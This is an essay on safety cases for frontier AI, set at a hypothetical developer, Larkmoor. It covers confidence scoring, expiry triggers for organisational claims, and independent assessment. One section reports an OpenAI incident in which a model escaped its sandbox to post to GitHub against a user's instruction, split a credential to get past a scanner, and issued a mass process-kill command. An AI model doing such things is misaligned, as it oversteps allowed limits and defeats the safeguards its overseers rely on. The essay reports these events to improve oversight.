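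They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Its probabilities matched the outcomes better than the site's own forecasts did. They then asked it how likely various defeaters of the cyber template were to hold up:

| Defeater | Panel's estimate |
|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Developers have incentives against shutting a model down | 67% |
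| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Models scheme and get around further training meant to reveal their abilities | 19% |

When Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, the estimates varied by only a few percentage points. They count this as an advantage because other people could reproduce the numbers, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The panel's fifty members are copies of one model, so a mistake the model learned in training is likely to affect all of them. Seven of the eight estimates also fell between 62% and 73%, although the doubts have little in common, which may mean that the panel wasn't distinguishing between the doubts very well.

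The estimates aren't about any particular company either. An author would learn more about whether Larkmoor's executives would switch off a profitable model from how they handled the last three holds. Barrett and colleagues regard the method as experimental and expect human experts to do the job for now, alone or with help from models.

### Deciding which doubt to investigate first

Because Assurance 2.0 leaves the top claim unsupported until somebody has dealt with every defeater, the order of investigation may seem unimportant. But a team that starts with the right doubt may discover early that the argument fails, and avoid weeks of work on parts that it will have to rewrite. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, then those that would force the widest changes if sustained. They rank the rest by a score:

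score = (w₁P + w₂I) / (w₃E)

Here *P* is the chance that the defeater will hold up, *I* is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if somebody refuted the defeater, and *E* is the effort needed to investigate it. The weights *w* reflect what the team cares about. With all weights set to one, the doubt about slow detection scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The doubt about executives scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85, so the team would look into detection first.

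In both scores *P* is much larger than *I*, so the ranking mostly reflects how likely each defeater is rather than how much it matters. With effort equal, a trivial doubt with a 90% chance and an impact of 0.01 would outrank a serious one with a 30% chance and an impact of 0.4. Multiplying *P* by *I*, as people usually do to estimate risk, would reverse that order. Barrett and colleagues recognize that the weights strongly affect the result and advise teams to try several.

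For organizational defeaters, the assumption that defeaters are independent causes more trouble. In the three-test example, suppose an author attaches the doubt about testing time to only one test. Refuting it there raises that test's chance of catching the flaw from 0.86 to 0.9 and appears to cut the chance that all three miss it by about 0.0008. Refuting it for all three tests cuts the true chance of a miss from 0.0134 to 0.001, a reduction about 16 times as large. An author who uses the score should therefore calculate *I* by changing the premise everywhere it appears. Barrett and colleagues have proposed extending their method to related defeaters but have not yet done so.

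They found it hard to justify any absolute figure for confidence, partly because it requires forecasting what people will do, and partly because a thorough case that records its doubts scores worse than a sloppy one that omits them. Bloomfield and Rushby let authors adjust the result by hand to correct for this, which brings back the subjective judgement that the numbers were meant to limit.

Residual risks are also a problem, because to accept a doubt about whether monitoring will notice novel attacks, somebody has to estimate the harm from attacks that nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 assurance-case practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and one positively. Barrett and colleagues conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that the numbers are useful for comparing versions of an argument and for asking "what if" questions, but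 should not be trusted as a measure of how safe a system is.

### Whether an honest case could ever pass

If seven parts each need 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall, a full safety case with hundreds of parts may never reach 95%. Organizational claims look especially unlikely to meet the standard for each part, because nobody can be 99.3% sure how executives will behave in a crisis. The exercise may therefore seem pointless, or worse, seem to reward whoever is most willing to inflate their confidence figures.

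*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, comes close to this view. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, published it as the authors' own opinion. They reviewed five companies' safety frameworks, dated from December 2023 to March 2025, and found that none set out a way to assign probabilities. Several of the frameworks have since changed. The authors suspect that an honest accounting would show unacceptable risk, and that the companies therefore have a strong incentive to avoid one.

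The essay examines company-wide policies, not a safety case for a particular model, but its argument applies to both. The argument may even be stronger for a very capable model, whose developer would have to show that determined spies can't steal it and that it isn't hiding its aims from its testers. Current tests can't settle whether a model is hiding its aims, however long the testers have.

Even so, Collman and colleagues want companies to publish numbers, including guesses, so that outsiders can dispute them. They ask for the total risk, the reliability of each safeguard, the rate at which tests miss dangers and the risk the company is willing to accept. This is compatible with what Barrett and colleagues found, because readers can learn which belief the developer is relying on even from a guess that is useless as a measure of safety.

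The usual defence of an imperfect case is that it exposes the premise that matters most. The three-test example did this by showing that checking the testing time helped more than adding a fourth test, but that result depended on the guessed probabilities. Suppose instead that each test catches the flaw with probability 0.8 when there is enough time and 0.6 when there isn't, and that Larkmoor is 95% confident that there was enough.

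| Chance that every test misses the flaw | First guesses | Second guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Three tests | 1.34% | 1.08% |
| Add a fourth test | 0.63% | 0.28% |
| Cut the doubt about testing time to a tenth | 0.22% | 0.83% |

On the second set of guesses, Larkmoor should run the fourth test. The defence therefore works only if the same premise ranks first across the range of reasonable guesses. If it doesn't, the calculation still shows that Larkmoor needs to find out how much worse the tests become when people hurry. Larkmoor could plant a known flaw in a model, give one team four days to find it and another twenty, and repeat this with other flaws until the difference is clear.

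An author can also replace a claim with one that is easier to support. Barrett and colleagues suggest moving the probability into the claim, so that "the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes "the chance of harm above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage". A reader may have more confidence in this weaker claim, and can see how much risk the developer proposes to take. A regulator might find that risk too high, but it is more useful to disagree about a stated level of risk than about what "unacceptable" means.

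None of this helps if a company will release the model whatever the case concludes. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause when safeguards are inadequate, and a competitor's launch could tempt any developer to treat an open defeater as a formality. Assurance 2.0 can't prevent that, but it leaves a record of the decision. Larkmoor's directors can leave the doubt about testing time open, which leaves the top claim unsupported, or accept it as a residual risk and give their reasons. On the first set of guesses, hurried tests would miss a dangerous flaw one time in eight, so if the directors accepted that risk, they would have to explain why they regard it as insignificant.

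## How to set expiry triggers and act on them

Expiry triggers suspend a claim in a safety case until somebody reviews it. They are meant to catch changes that can make a claim false after Larkmoor's directors approve a release, even if the directors had settled every doubt by then. For example, responders may resign, managers may shorten the next round of tests, or a new chief executive may not know about the hold rule.

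### Where the idea comes from

Around 1990, the US Army was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead while the Soviet Union was collapsing. Extrapolating from current trends no longer worked, so researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed a method that starts from the assumptions behind an existing plan. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if its negation would significantly change the plan, which is nearly the same test used to find the premises of a safety case. For each important assumption that could fail within the planning period, the planners choose a signpost, "an event or threshold that clearly indicates the changing vulnerability of an assumption".

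They also choose shaping actions, which usually try to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails. Larkmoor employs a sixth responder as a shaping action, so that the rota stays at its minimum of five when somebody resigns. Its automatic pause when nobody answers an alert is a hedging action.

Dewar and colleagues retell an example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a very expensive gas platform. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold. Prices might fall if relations with Moscow improved, because European countries could then drop their informal 35% limit on the Soviet share of their oil and gas markets. Shell's planners listed people who might lead a Soviet reform movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. When Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic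 adviser in 1985, Shell's planners already knew that this might lead to lower gas prices.

Most signposts are less clear. The Army's planners also imagined the United Nations replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and found no single event that would settle whether this was happening. Even seven UN interventions in a row would have been ambiguous, so somebody had to judge how many were enough. Dewar and colleagues prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent, which is good advice for a company where the person reporting a number may want the model released.

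Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, adapted the method to accidents in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015). She defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety assumption has broken or become dangerously weak. Each indicator must come with the assumption it checks, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. One of her examples is NASA's independent technical authority, which could protect the shuttle only if engineers brought it their requests. Engineers might work around it if approvals took too long, so the time per approval is an indicator, and a significant rise should lead to a review of the cause.

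The two approaches differ over probability. If a list of assumptions is too long, Dewar and colleagues would drop those with the lowest risk, which is roughly importance multiplied by the chance of failure. Leveson distrusts such estimates and asks only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. Her example is the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. Engineers assumed one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two happened in the first 52,000. Her approach seems better for organizational claims, because a safety lead could obviously resign this year even though nobody can calculate the chance of it.

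UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, ties numbers to claims most directly. It requires safety performance indicators, metrics that each use "a threshold comparison to condition a claim". Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that the claim is violated when the value crosses the threshold. A claim can also fail while its indicator looks fine, for example if Larkmoor has five trained responders but nobody awake at the post.

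The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, which count harm that has already happened, from leading indicators, which are meant to give warning. The blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives collisions as an example of a lagging indicator and one sensor's failures to detect pedestrians as an example of a leading one. The standard does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends metrics for safety culture, so the method isn't limited to vehicle components.

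*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) sets out the idea of a dynamic safety case, in which engineers keep the whole argument current by re-examining the designers' original assumptions while the system is in use. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts this with the traditional view that if an argument has to be updated after a system enters service, it was invalid to begin with. The traditional view suits organizational claims badly, because Larkmoor can have five responders in March and four in May without anybody having made a mistake in March.

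People still discuss dynamic safety cases more than they use them. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work beside people, says practical applications are scarce. Feakins and colleagues want frontier AI developers to treat safety cases as dynamic documents too, and cite a 2008 complaint about safety cases that become "shelf-ware".

An expiry trigger falls between a signpost, which is a warning that an assumption is getting weaker, and a crossed threshold in UL 4600, which means that a claim is false. The trigger lets Larkmoor act before anyone proves that something is wrong.

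### Dates, events, floors and trends

A date is the crudest trigger and the hardest to dispute. If the staffing claim lapses on 1 March, the review happens even if nobody has noticed a problem, and it may find a change that nobody thought to measure. But if a team breaks up two weeks into a six-month period, the date alone won't prompt a review until the period ends.

Event triggers respond faster, provided somebody recognizes the event. Larkmoor doesn't want every resignation to end a claim, so it lists the posts whose loss would. It can copy these from its staffing baseline. It can grade each reorganization by what could go wrong, as the nuclear industry does. The trigger for overrulings needs careful wording because, under the claim about the safety lead's authority, only the board can lift a hold, and only in writing.

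A floor works well for anything Larkmoor can count, especially if the number comes from a technical claim. However, it fires only once the value is already too low. A trend trigger can fire earlier, but it produces more false alarms.

Different kinds of triggers can also be combined. Dewar and colleagues suggest that planners might start watching some signposts only after another has appeared. For example, Larkmoor could check the rota daily for a month after a reorganization.

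### Thirty days, then 27, 24 and 21

Larkmoor has released four models since its board accepted the first safety case. Testers had 30 working days for the first model, the baseline, and 27 for each of the other three.

| Release | Testing days | Change from the previous release | Change from the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | | |
| Second | 27 | −10% | −10% |
| Third | 24 | −11% | −20% |
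| Fourth | 21 | −12.5% | −30% |

Testing time never falls below the 20-day floor, and no single cut exceeds 13%. But Larkmoor also has a trigger that fires when testing time falls more than 25% below the baseline, to less than 22.5 days, and the fourth release sets it off.

Suppose Larkmoor had compared each release only with the one before and set the trigger at a 15% cut. The trigger would not have fired for any of the four releases. If the cuts continued, the fifth release would have 18 days of testing, which is below the floor, but the trigger still wouldn't fire because the cut from 21 days is only 14%. It would first fire at the sixth release, when testing is down to 15 days.

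A rule about single steps fails here because small cuts compound. If every release may cut testing by a fraction *s*, then after *n* cuts the share left is

(1 − s)ⁿ

With *s* at 13%, five cuts leave 0.87⁵, or just under half, of the original period. People make the same error without a formula. Leveson notes that they tend to imagine simple, dramatic causes of failure and have trouble with slow, cumulative ones. At each release, Larkmoor's head of testing could truthfully report that the testers had only three days less than for the previous release.

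Since the baseline is fixed, the 25% trigger acts as a second floor at 75% of the baseline. It gives an early warning only if it is above the ordinary 20-day floor, which requires a baseline of at least 27 days. With a baseline of 26 days, the trigger would be 19.5 days, and the ordinary floor would be reached first. The baseline changes only when the board accepts a revised safety case. If Larkmoor reset it after each release, the cumulative rule would turn back into a comparison with the previous release.

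The decline might still be harmless. If testing periods varied at random, four of them would come out in descending order one time in 24, because there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 ways to order them. The testers may also have better tools than they did for the first model. The claim that they had at least 20 days is true of the fourth release, so it has not expired. The trigger belongs on the companion claim that testing was sufficient, because a shrinking schedule gives reason to doubt it.

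A reviewer would compare the four test plans and check the estimated chance, when testing stopped, that more testing would have found a new type of failure. If the testers completed every plan and that estimate stayed below 1% each time, the board could restore the claim and accept 21 days as the new baseline. The claim would then need a new trigger, because 75% of 21 days is below the floor. If the plans got shorter to fit the launch dates, Larkmoor has to put the missing tests back.

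### How OpenAI suspended a model and brought it back

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a real suspension. The company had given a limited group of staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model did things that the company's existing evaluations had not caught.

In one test, a user told the model to post results only to the messaging service Slack, but the task instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model because it was using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so the scanner never processed the whole credential.

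OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the incidents into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access under monitoring.

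OpenAI responded well in stopping the use that had caused the trouble, making its return depend on a test, and restoring only limited access. But it had to decide most of this during the incident. The published account doesn't give a threshold set in advance, the dates of the pause, or the names of those who ordered and ended it.

The test for restoring access was also fairly weak. OpenAI replayed the same incidents it had studied to design the safeguards, so passing shows mainly that they work on known problems. OpenAI acknowledges that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way twice. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine. The command timed out, and it is unclear whether OpenAI would have called it low-severity if it had run.

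OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access returned. On the day it published this, it found that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement may still be accurate, because it was about internal use of one model and the break-in came from cyber evaluations. Even so, an author who restores a claim should state exactly which uses it covers, or readers will assume it covers more.

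### What Larkmoor decides beforehand

Before any trigger fires, Larkmoor answers the questions that OpenAI had to settle during its incident. The first is who declares that a claim has expired. Leveson suggests that an independent group, rather than project managers under conflicting pressures, may need to do the monitoring and act on it. Larkmoor gives the job to its internal auditor, who has no launch to deliver and reports to the board. If a trigger depends on something a computer can count, such as testing days, the software marks the claim as expired and the auditor only confirms the count.

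The register also lists which other claims lose support when one expires. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect" in which one change to a safety case forces others, which are hard to find when documents are poorly structured. If Larkmoor loses its fifth responder, the claim that alerts arrive on time loses support, and so does the claim that Larkmoor can stop an escaped model before it causes serious harm. Every model in use relies on that last claim, whereas an expired claim about testing affects only the release it concerns.

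The restriction should match the claim that failed. For driverless cars, Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lower speeds to limits on where the cars may go to grounding the whole fleet. Larkmoor can likewise remove a model's internet access, ban its unsupervised use at night, or switch it off. If the testing claim for a new model expires, Larkmoor holds back that model but has no reason to withdraw the previous one.

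A grace period lets existing use continue while somebody repairs the claim. Its length should depend on how long the company can manage without the claim. With four responders, each must cover the alert post for 42 hours a week (168 / 4), only slightly more than their contracted hours. They can do that until one of them falls ill or takes a holiday, so a grace period of two weeks is reasonable, but three months is too long. With three responders, each would have to work 56 hours a week, so Larkmoor allows no grace period. During any grace period, the claim still counts as unsupported, so Larkmoor can't cite it for a new release.

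The person whose launch is waiting can't extend the grace period or restore the claim. Restoring it also takes more than getting the number back above the floor. A fifth responder counts only after passing the exercise with planted alerts, and somebody has to find out why the last one left. If the chief executive ignored a hold, his promise not to ignore another is weak evidence. The board would want to see a later hold stand when he wanted it lifted. Until then, Larkmoor can claim only that the safety lead has a right to be heard.

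### When the EU Code requires an update

The EU Code (Samwald et al.) requires a developer to give the European AI Office a Model Report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable. The report must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These conditions are in effect expiry triggers, and if one occurs, the developer has to update the report.

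Other grounds for an update include material changes in the model's abilities or uses, serious incidents or near misses, and developments that undermine the original tests. None of the Code's examples concerns the developer's staff, but the Code asks for whatever conditions are reasonably foreseeable, and a resignation surely is. If Larkmoor lists "fewer than five trained responders" as a condition, a resignation that leaves four obliges it to act. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise listing as few conditions as possible, but that could leave out foreseeable ones that the Code asks for.

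The deadline for an update depends on what triggers it. If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update and a full risk assessment before the changed model goes on the market. For other grounds, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of them, which could mean a week or a quarter. Once the developer has confirmed an update, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. It can delay access by up to 15 business days if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly supplies an interim report.

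The passage of time is also a trigger. Developers update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless a more capable model is coming within a month, the current model counts as at least about as safe as a reference model, or its capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. The last exemption is a problem for organizational premises. If the same model stays on sale for a year while half the safety team leaves, the six-month rule doesn't require a new report.

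The Code partly covers this gap by requiring developers to review their overall safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that people are not following it. The review must list every departure from the framework and the reasons for it. A year is a long time for an AI company, so Larkmoor reviews its organizational claims every six months, whether or not the model has changed.

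The grounds for an update also require a full risk assessment. If the developer then finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. An update doesn't by itself take the model off the market, so Larkmoor still needs its own rule for what happens to the model in the meantime.

### How triggers stop working

Staff will ignore triggers that fire too often. Suppose Larkmoor has 20 triggers and checks each one weekly, and each check has a 1% chance of firing the trigger when nothing is wrong. Larkmoor will get about ten false expiries a year. If a real problem causes one more, about ten in eleven expiries will be false, and staff will reasonably expect the next one to be false.

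Requiring the same result two weeks running would cut false expiries to about one in ten years, if the errors were independent. They may not be, since a clerk who miscounts the rota this week will probably miscount it next week. A week's delay is also acceptable for testing trends but not for a failed emergency stop. OpenAI had a similar problem with the monitor on its long-running model. It made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less, which it says did not weaken the safeguards.

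Too many indicators can be as bad as oversensitive ones. Leveson reports that NASA's shuttle programme collected 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and none of them helped predict the accident. When researchers applied a method based on her work to a drinking-water plant, they found 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. The staff adopted 14. This suggests people who have to act on a list will shorten it, though it doesn't show that the 14 have prevented anything.

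Companies also move the threshold when they reach it. In 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Leveson writes that the plant had turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, most likely to save money, and raised the high-temperature alarm's threshold to match the warmer storage, which removed any early warning. An audit two years before had noted most of the practices that led to the accident, but the company never made sure they were fixed.

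The equivalent at Larkmoor would be a manager who has only 19 days of testing and argues that 18 were always enough. He might be right, but he should have to show it from the technical claims, at a time when no release depends on the answer. Larkmoor therefore gives its floors the same protection against sudden changes as its hold rule. Without that protection, a company can drop a rule just as it begins to apply, which is what critics said Anthropic did when it changed its pledge to pause.

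Waivers, which excuse one release from the floor without changing it, do the same damage more slowly. Leveson lists routine waivers among the causes of the Columbia accident. An uneventful release under one waiver is poor evidence that the next will be safe, though it makes the next look harmless. If every waived release carried a 5% chance of serious harm, five in a row would still pass without incident 77% of the time. Larkmoor's waivers cover one release, carry a director's name, and lapse automatically. A second waiver of the same trigger within a year makes the claim expire until the board has reviewed it.

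Finally, something can go wrong without setting off any trigger. Ratiu and colleagues propose indicators for monitoring the other indicators, including one for losses that occurred without any lower-level threshold being crossed. After every serious incident, Larkmoor's auditor asks which trigger should have fired. Any employee can also ask the auditor to declare a claim expired, because the people doing the work may notice a problem that the register's writers did not anticipate.

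### Automatic expiry or judgment

Leveson wants companies to write their action plans before an assumption fails, because people rationalize and avoid conclusions that are stressful or conflict with other goals. An automatic trigger helps because no employee has to argue for stopping two days before a launch, when she could be pressured into backing down.

The argument for judgment is that the numbers are only proxies for what matters. A strong team of four may handle alerts better than a weak team of six, and a manager who knows that the trigger counts names on the rota can keep names there to avoid setting it off. An automatic halt can also cause harm, for example by switching off a model that Larkmoor uses to monitor its other models. Some changes, such as a slow loss of confidence in the safety lead, never produce a clear number, a problem the Army's planners also had with the UN.

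Larkmoor can combine automatic expiry with human judgment by having a claim lose its support automatically and then letting people decide whether to restore it. A needless expiry means some days of delay and a review to pay for, but if an executive wrongly decides that a claim still holds, nobody may find out until there is an accident. If the expired claim is that Larkmoor can switch off a running model, use of that model should also stop automatically, though engineers have to check beforehand that stopping it is safe. When the trigger is a trend, such as the fall in testing time, the first step is a review, since the trend might have a good explanation.

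### Larkmoor's register

The register lists the four claims as Larkmoor's reviewer has revised them. The baseline of 40 alerts a day and the limits on overrulings and stop times are Larkmoor's first guesses, and it will revise them once it has a year of records.

| | 1. Testing time | 2. Authority | 3. Staffing | 4. Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Testers have at least 20 working days with the final checkpoint before the release decision, and testing is sufficient | The safety lead can hold a release, and only the board can overrule her, in writing | At least five trained responders staff one round-the-clock post, which gets no more than 60 alerts a day | 95% of top-severity alerts reach someone with stop authority within 30 minutes, with nights and weekends counted separately |
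| Defeater | Testers left out tests to meet the launch date | A release went ahead during a hold | People on the rota are on leave, on loan or untrained | Alerts arrive on time, but nobody stops the model |
| Date trigger | Every release | 12 months without a hold or an exercise | Six months | Six months |
| Event trigger | Anyone retrains the model after testing | Anyone but the board lifts a hold, the safety lead leaves, or the hold rule changes | A reorganization affects the post, or anyone changes the monitor's sensitivity | A model runs for more than 120 minutes after an escape, in a drill or in real use |
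| Floor trigger | Fewer than 20 days, or a 1% or higher chance of a new failure type | Any hold ignored | Fewer than five responders, or more than 60 alerts a day over a week | Below 95% in either count |
| Trend trigger | More than 25% below the 30-day baseline | Three overrulings by the board in a year | Alerts more than 25% above the baseline of 40 a day | Average time to stop a model more than 25% above the baseline |
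| Also loses support | The technical claims that rest on those tests | Every claim that a bad test result would stop a release | Claim 4, for all models | The claim that Larkmoor can stop a model before serious harm |
| Response | Hold the release | Hold all releases until the board has met | Add no new models or uses, and after the grace period run models only while a responder is on duty | Pause every model that works without supervision |
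| Grace period | None | None | Two weeks with four responders, none with three | None |
| Restored by | Completing the missing tests, or a review that explains the shorter period | A later hold that stands against a senior objection | A fifth responder who has passed the exercise, or fewer alerts with no loss of sensitivity | Repairing the fault, then a new series of unannounced drills |

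## How outsiders can check the claims

Larkmoor writes every entry in its register itself. Its auditor counts the testing days, its software times the alerts, and its directors record why they lifted a hold. If the company's safety practice gets worse, its reports will probably get worse too, because the same people do the safety work and write the reports under the same deadlines. This can happen without anyone lying, since a manager who cut testing may sincerely believe the remaining tests were enough.

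The usual remedy is to have a person or body independent of the developer check the safety case. How much this helps depends on what the assessor can see, whom they can talk to, what they can publish and who pays them.

### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in the Nimrod Review of 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because the fleet had flown for more than thirty years, and that writing the case had become paperwork. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, presented the safety case as finished when it had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

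The safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which supported it without properly reading the manufacturer's reports. Outside review adds very little when the reviewer simply trusts the insiders.

Leveson offered a more general explanation in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation. People trying to show that a system is safe suffer from confirmation bias. They look for evidence that it is safe and read ambiguous evidence the same way. Organizational claims seem especially exposed to this bias. For example, Larkmoor's head of testing has watched the safety lead stop two launches, so when he reads that the board lifted her third hold, he will take it as proof that the process works.

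Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", make them short and readable, and have the people who run the system produce them. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe rather than safe.

Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion, and say these result from doing safety cases badly. They respond similarly to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. They say the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They add that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

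This reply is a little too convenient, since one can say of any failed safety case that it was done badly. The Nimrod case came from a major aircraft manufacturer, in an industry whose record AI developers cite as a reason to use safety cases. Still, defenders and critics of the method have moved closer. Eliminative argumentation, which builds a safety case by raising doubts and trying to eliminate them, incorporates Leveson's point that somebody should be trying to prove the case wrong. For organizational claims, an employee whose pay rise depends on the executive under scrutiny is poorly placed to do this.

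### Policies, records, interviews and presence

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether Larkmoor's safety lead can hold a release in practice. The policy gives the safety lead that power, and the decision records list three holds she has made. In an interview, an engineer mentions a fourth hold that she drafted but dropped after a phone call. The assessor then sits in on the next release meeting and notices that the launch announcement is already scheduled for the following morning.

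| Larkmoor's claim | Policies | Decision records | Staff interviews | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time | The 20-day rule | Access logs and dated test plans | Tests that people never dared to propose | Whether testers are waiting for access today |
| Authority | Who may hold a release | Past holds and the reasons for lifting them | Holds that the safety lead never asked for | How executives react when she objects |
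| Staffing | The posts that should exist | Rotas and log-ins | Who is on loan to a product team | Who is at the alert post at night |
| Escalation | The route on paper | Response times for past alerts | Warnings that staff kept to themselves | How an unannounced drill goes |

A review based on documents can still be rigorous. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report of summer 2025, it read both the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained more nonpublic evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February 2026 report, drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This much access is enough to find flaws in an argument, but Anthropic supplied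 the drafts and the answers, and a reviewer can only ask about things she has some reason to suspect.

Outsiders should find these claims easier to check if they work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who follow decisions about how models are built and deployed, speak directly to employees, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic was describing what it hoped for, since many details were still unsettled when it published the post.

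Having an assessor on site also has drawbacks. Staff may behave better while she is watching, and after a year among them she may come to share their belief that the aircraft is safe.

### Which records to open

Larkmoor keeps ten records for each of its four releases, including the test plan, the access log and the release decision. Suppose that four of the 40 are false, and that the assessor has time to check ten, which she picks at random. She misses the problem only if all four false records are among the 30 she leaves closed. The chance of this is 30/40 for the first, then 29/39 for the second, and so on, so the chance that she finds at least one is

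P = 1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.70

If four of 40 records are false, an outside reviewer who checks ten at random has a 70% chance of drawing at least one of the four. That is decent for a quarter of the work, but she would have to check 21 records to reach 95%. If only one record is false, she has a 25% chance of drawing it. She also has to recognize a false record when she reads one. If she does so only half the time, her chance of catching at least one of the four drops from 70% to 42%.

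Interviews can considerably improve an outside reviewer's chance of finding a false record. Suppose four of 40 records are false, and three of those four come from the fourth release, which the testers tell her was rushed. If she checks six of that release's ten records, she has a 97% chance of finding a false one, compared with 49% if she picks six at random from all 40. But the testers may be wrong, or may be steering her away from something worse, so she should keep part of her time for a random sample.

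The calculation is invalid if Larkmoor chooses the ten records. It also assumes that the list is complete, but a test that nobody ran may have left no record. The assessor should therefore get the full list and copies of everything on it before she announces which ten she has chosen, and compare the list with what people remember.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Ten days later, the company published the areas it wanted assessors to cover and the principles it wanted them to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives companies time to fix what assessors find before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

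| Assessor | What it assesses | Size and duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people, four months | Two reports, with redactions on OpenAI's request |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
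| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Some findings, though the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Most of these details come from Mowshowitz, who calls the four assessors good picks and is glad the work is happening. He also notes that none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo, for example, will assess four claims, including that training did not reward subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use. All four are about models, so an assessor could confirm them without learning whether anyone at OpenAI can stop a release.

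The second Transluce assessment might get closer to Larkmoor's second claim, much of which is about how test results inform release decisions. OpenAI and Transluce intend the assessment to include information on this, but so far they have only the intention.

The rules on talking to staff matter most for organizational premises. Apollo can't publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, adds that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

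OpenAI has some reason for the attestation rule, since a single engineer can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and a published report would be hard to retract. For facts about a model, the rule may do little harm, because Apollo can often test them itself. But if an engineer says that her manager told her to stop writing objections down, there may be no log to confirm it, and Apollo would need OpenAI's agreement to publish evidence against OpenAI. An employee who wants to report something privately would also have to accept that the company will hear about the conversation first, which removes much of the reason for going to an outsider.

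*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from a group of evaluation organizations called the AI Evaluator Forum, asks for candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff, unfiltered communication with the company's board, and the same access as senior employees doing comparable risk assessments. It says redactions should be temporary and made only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. More than 100 people signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

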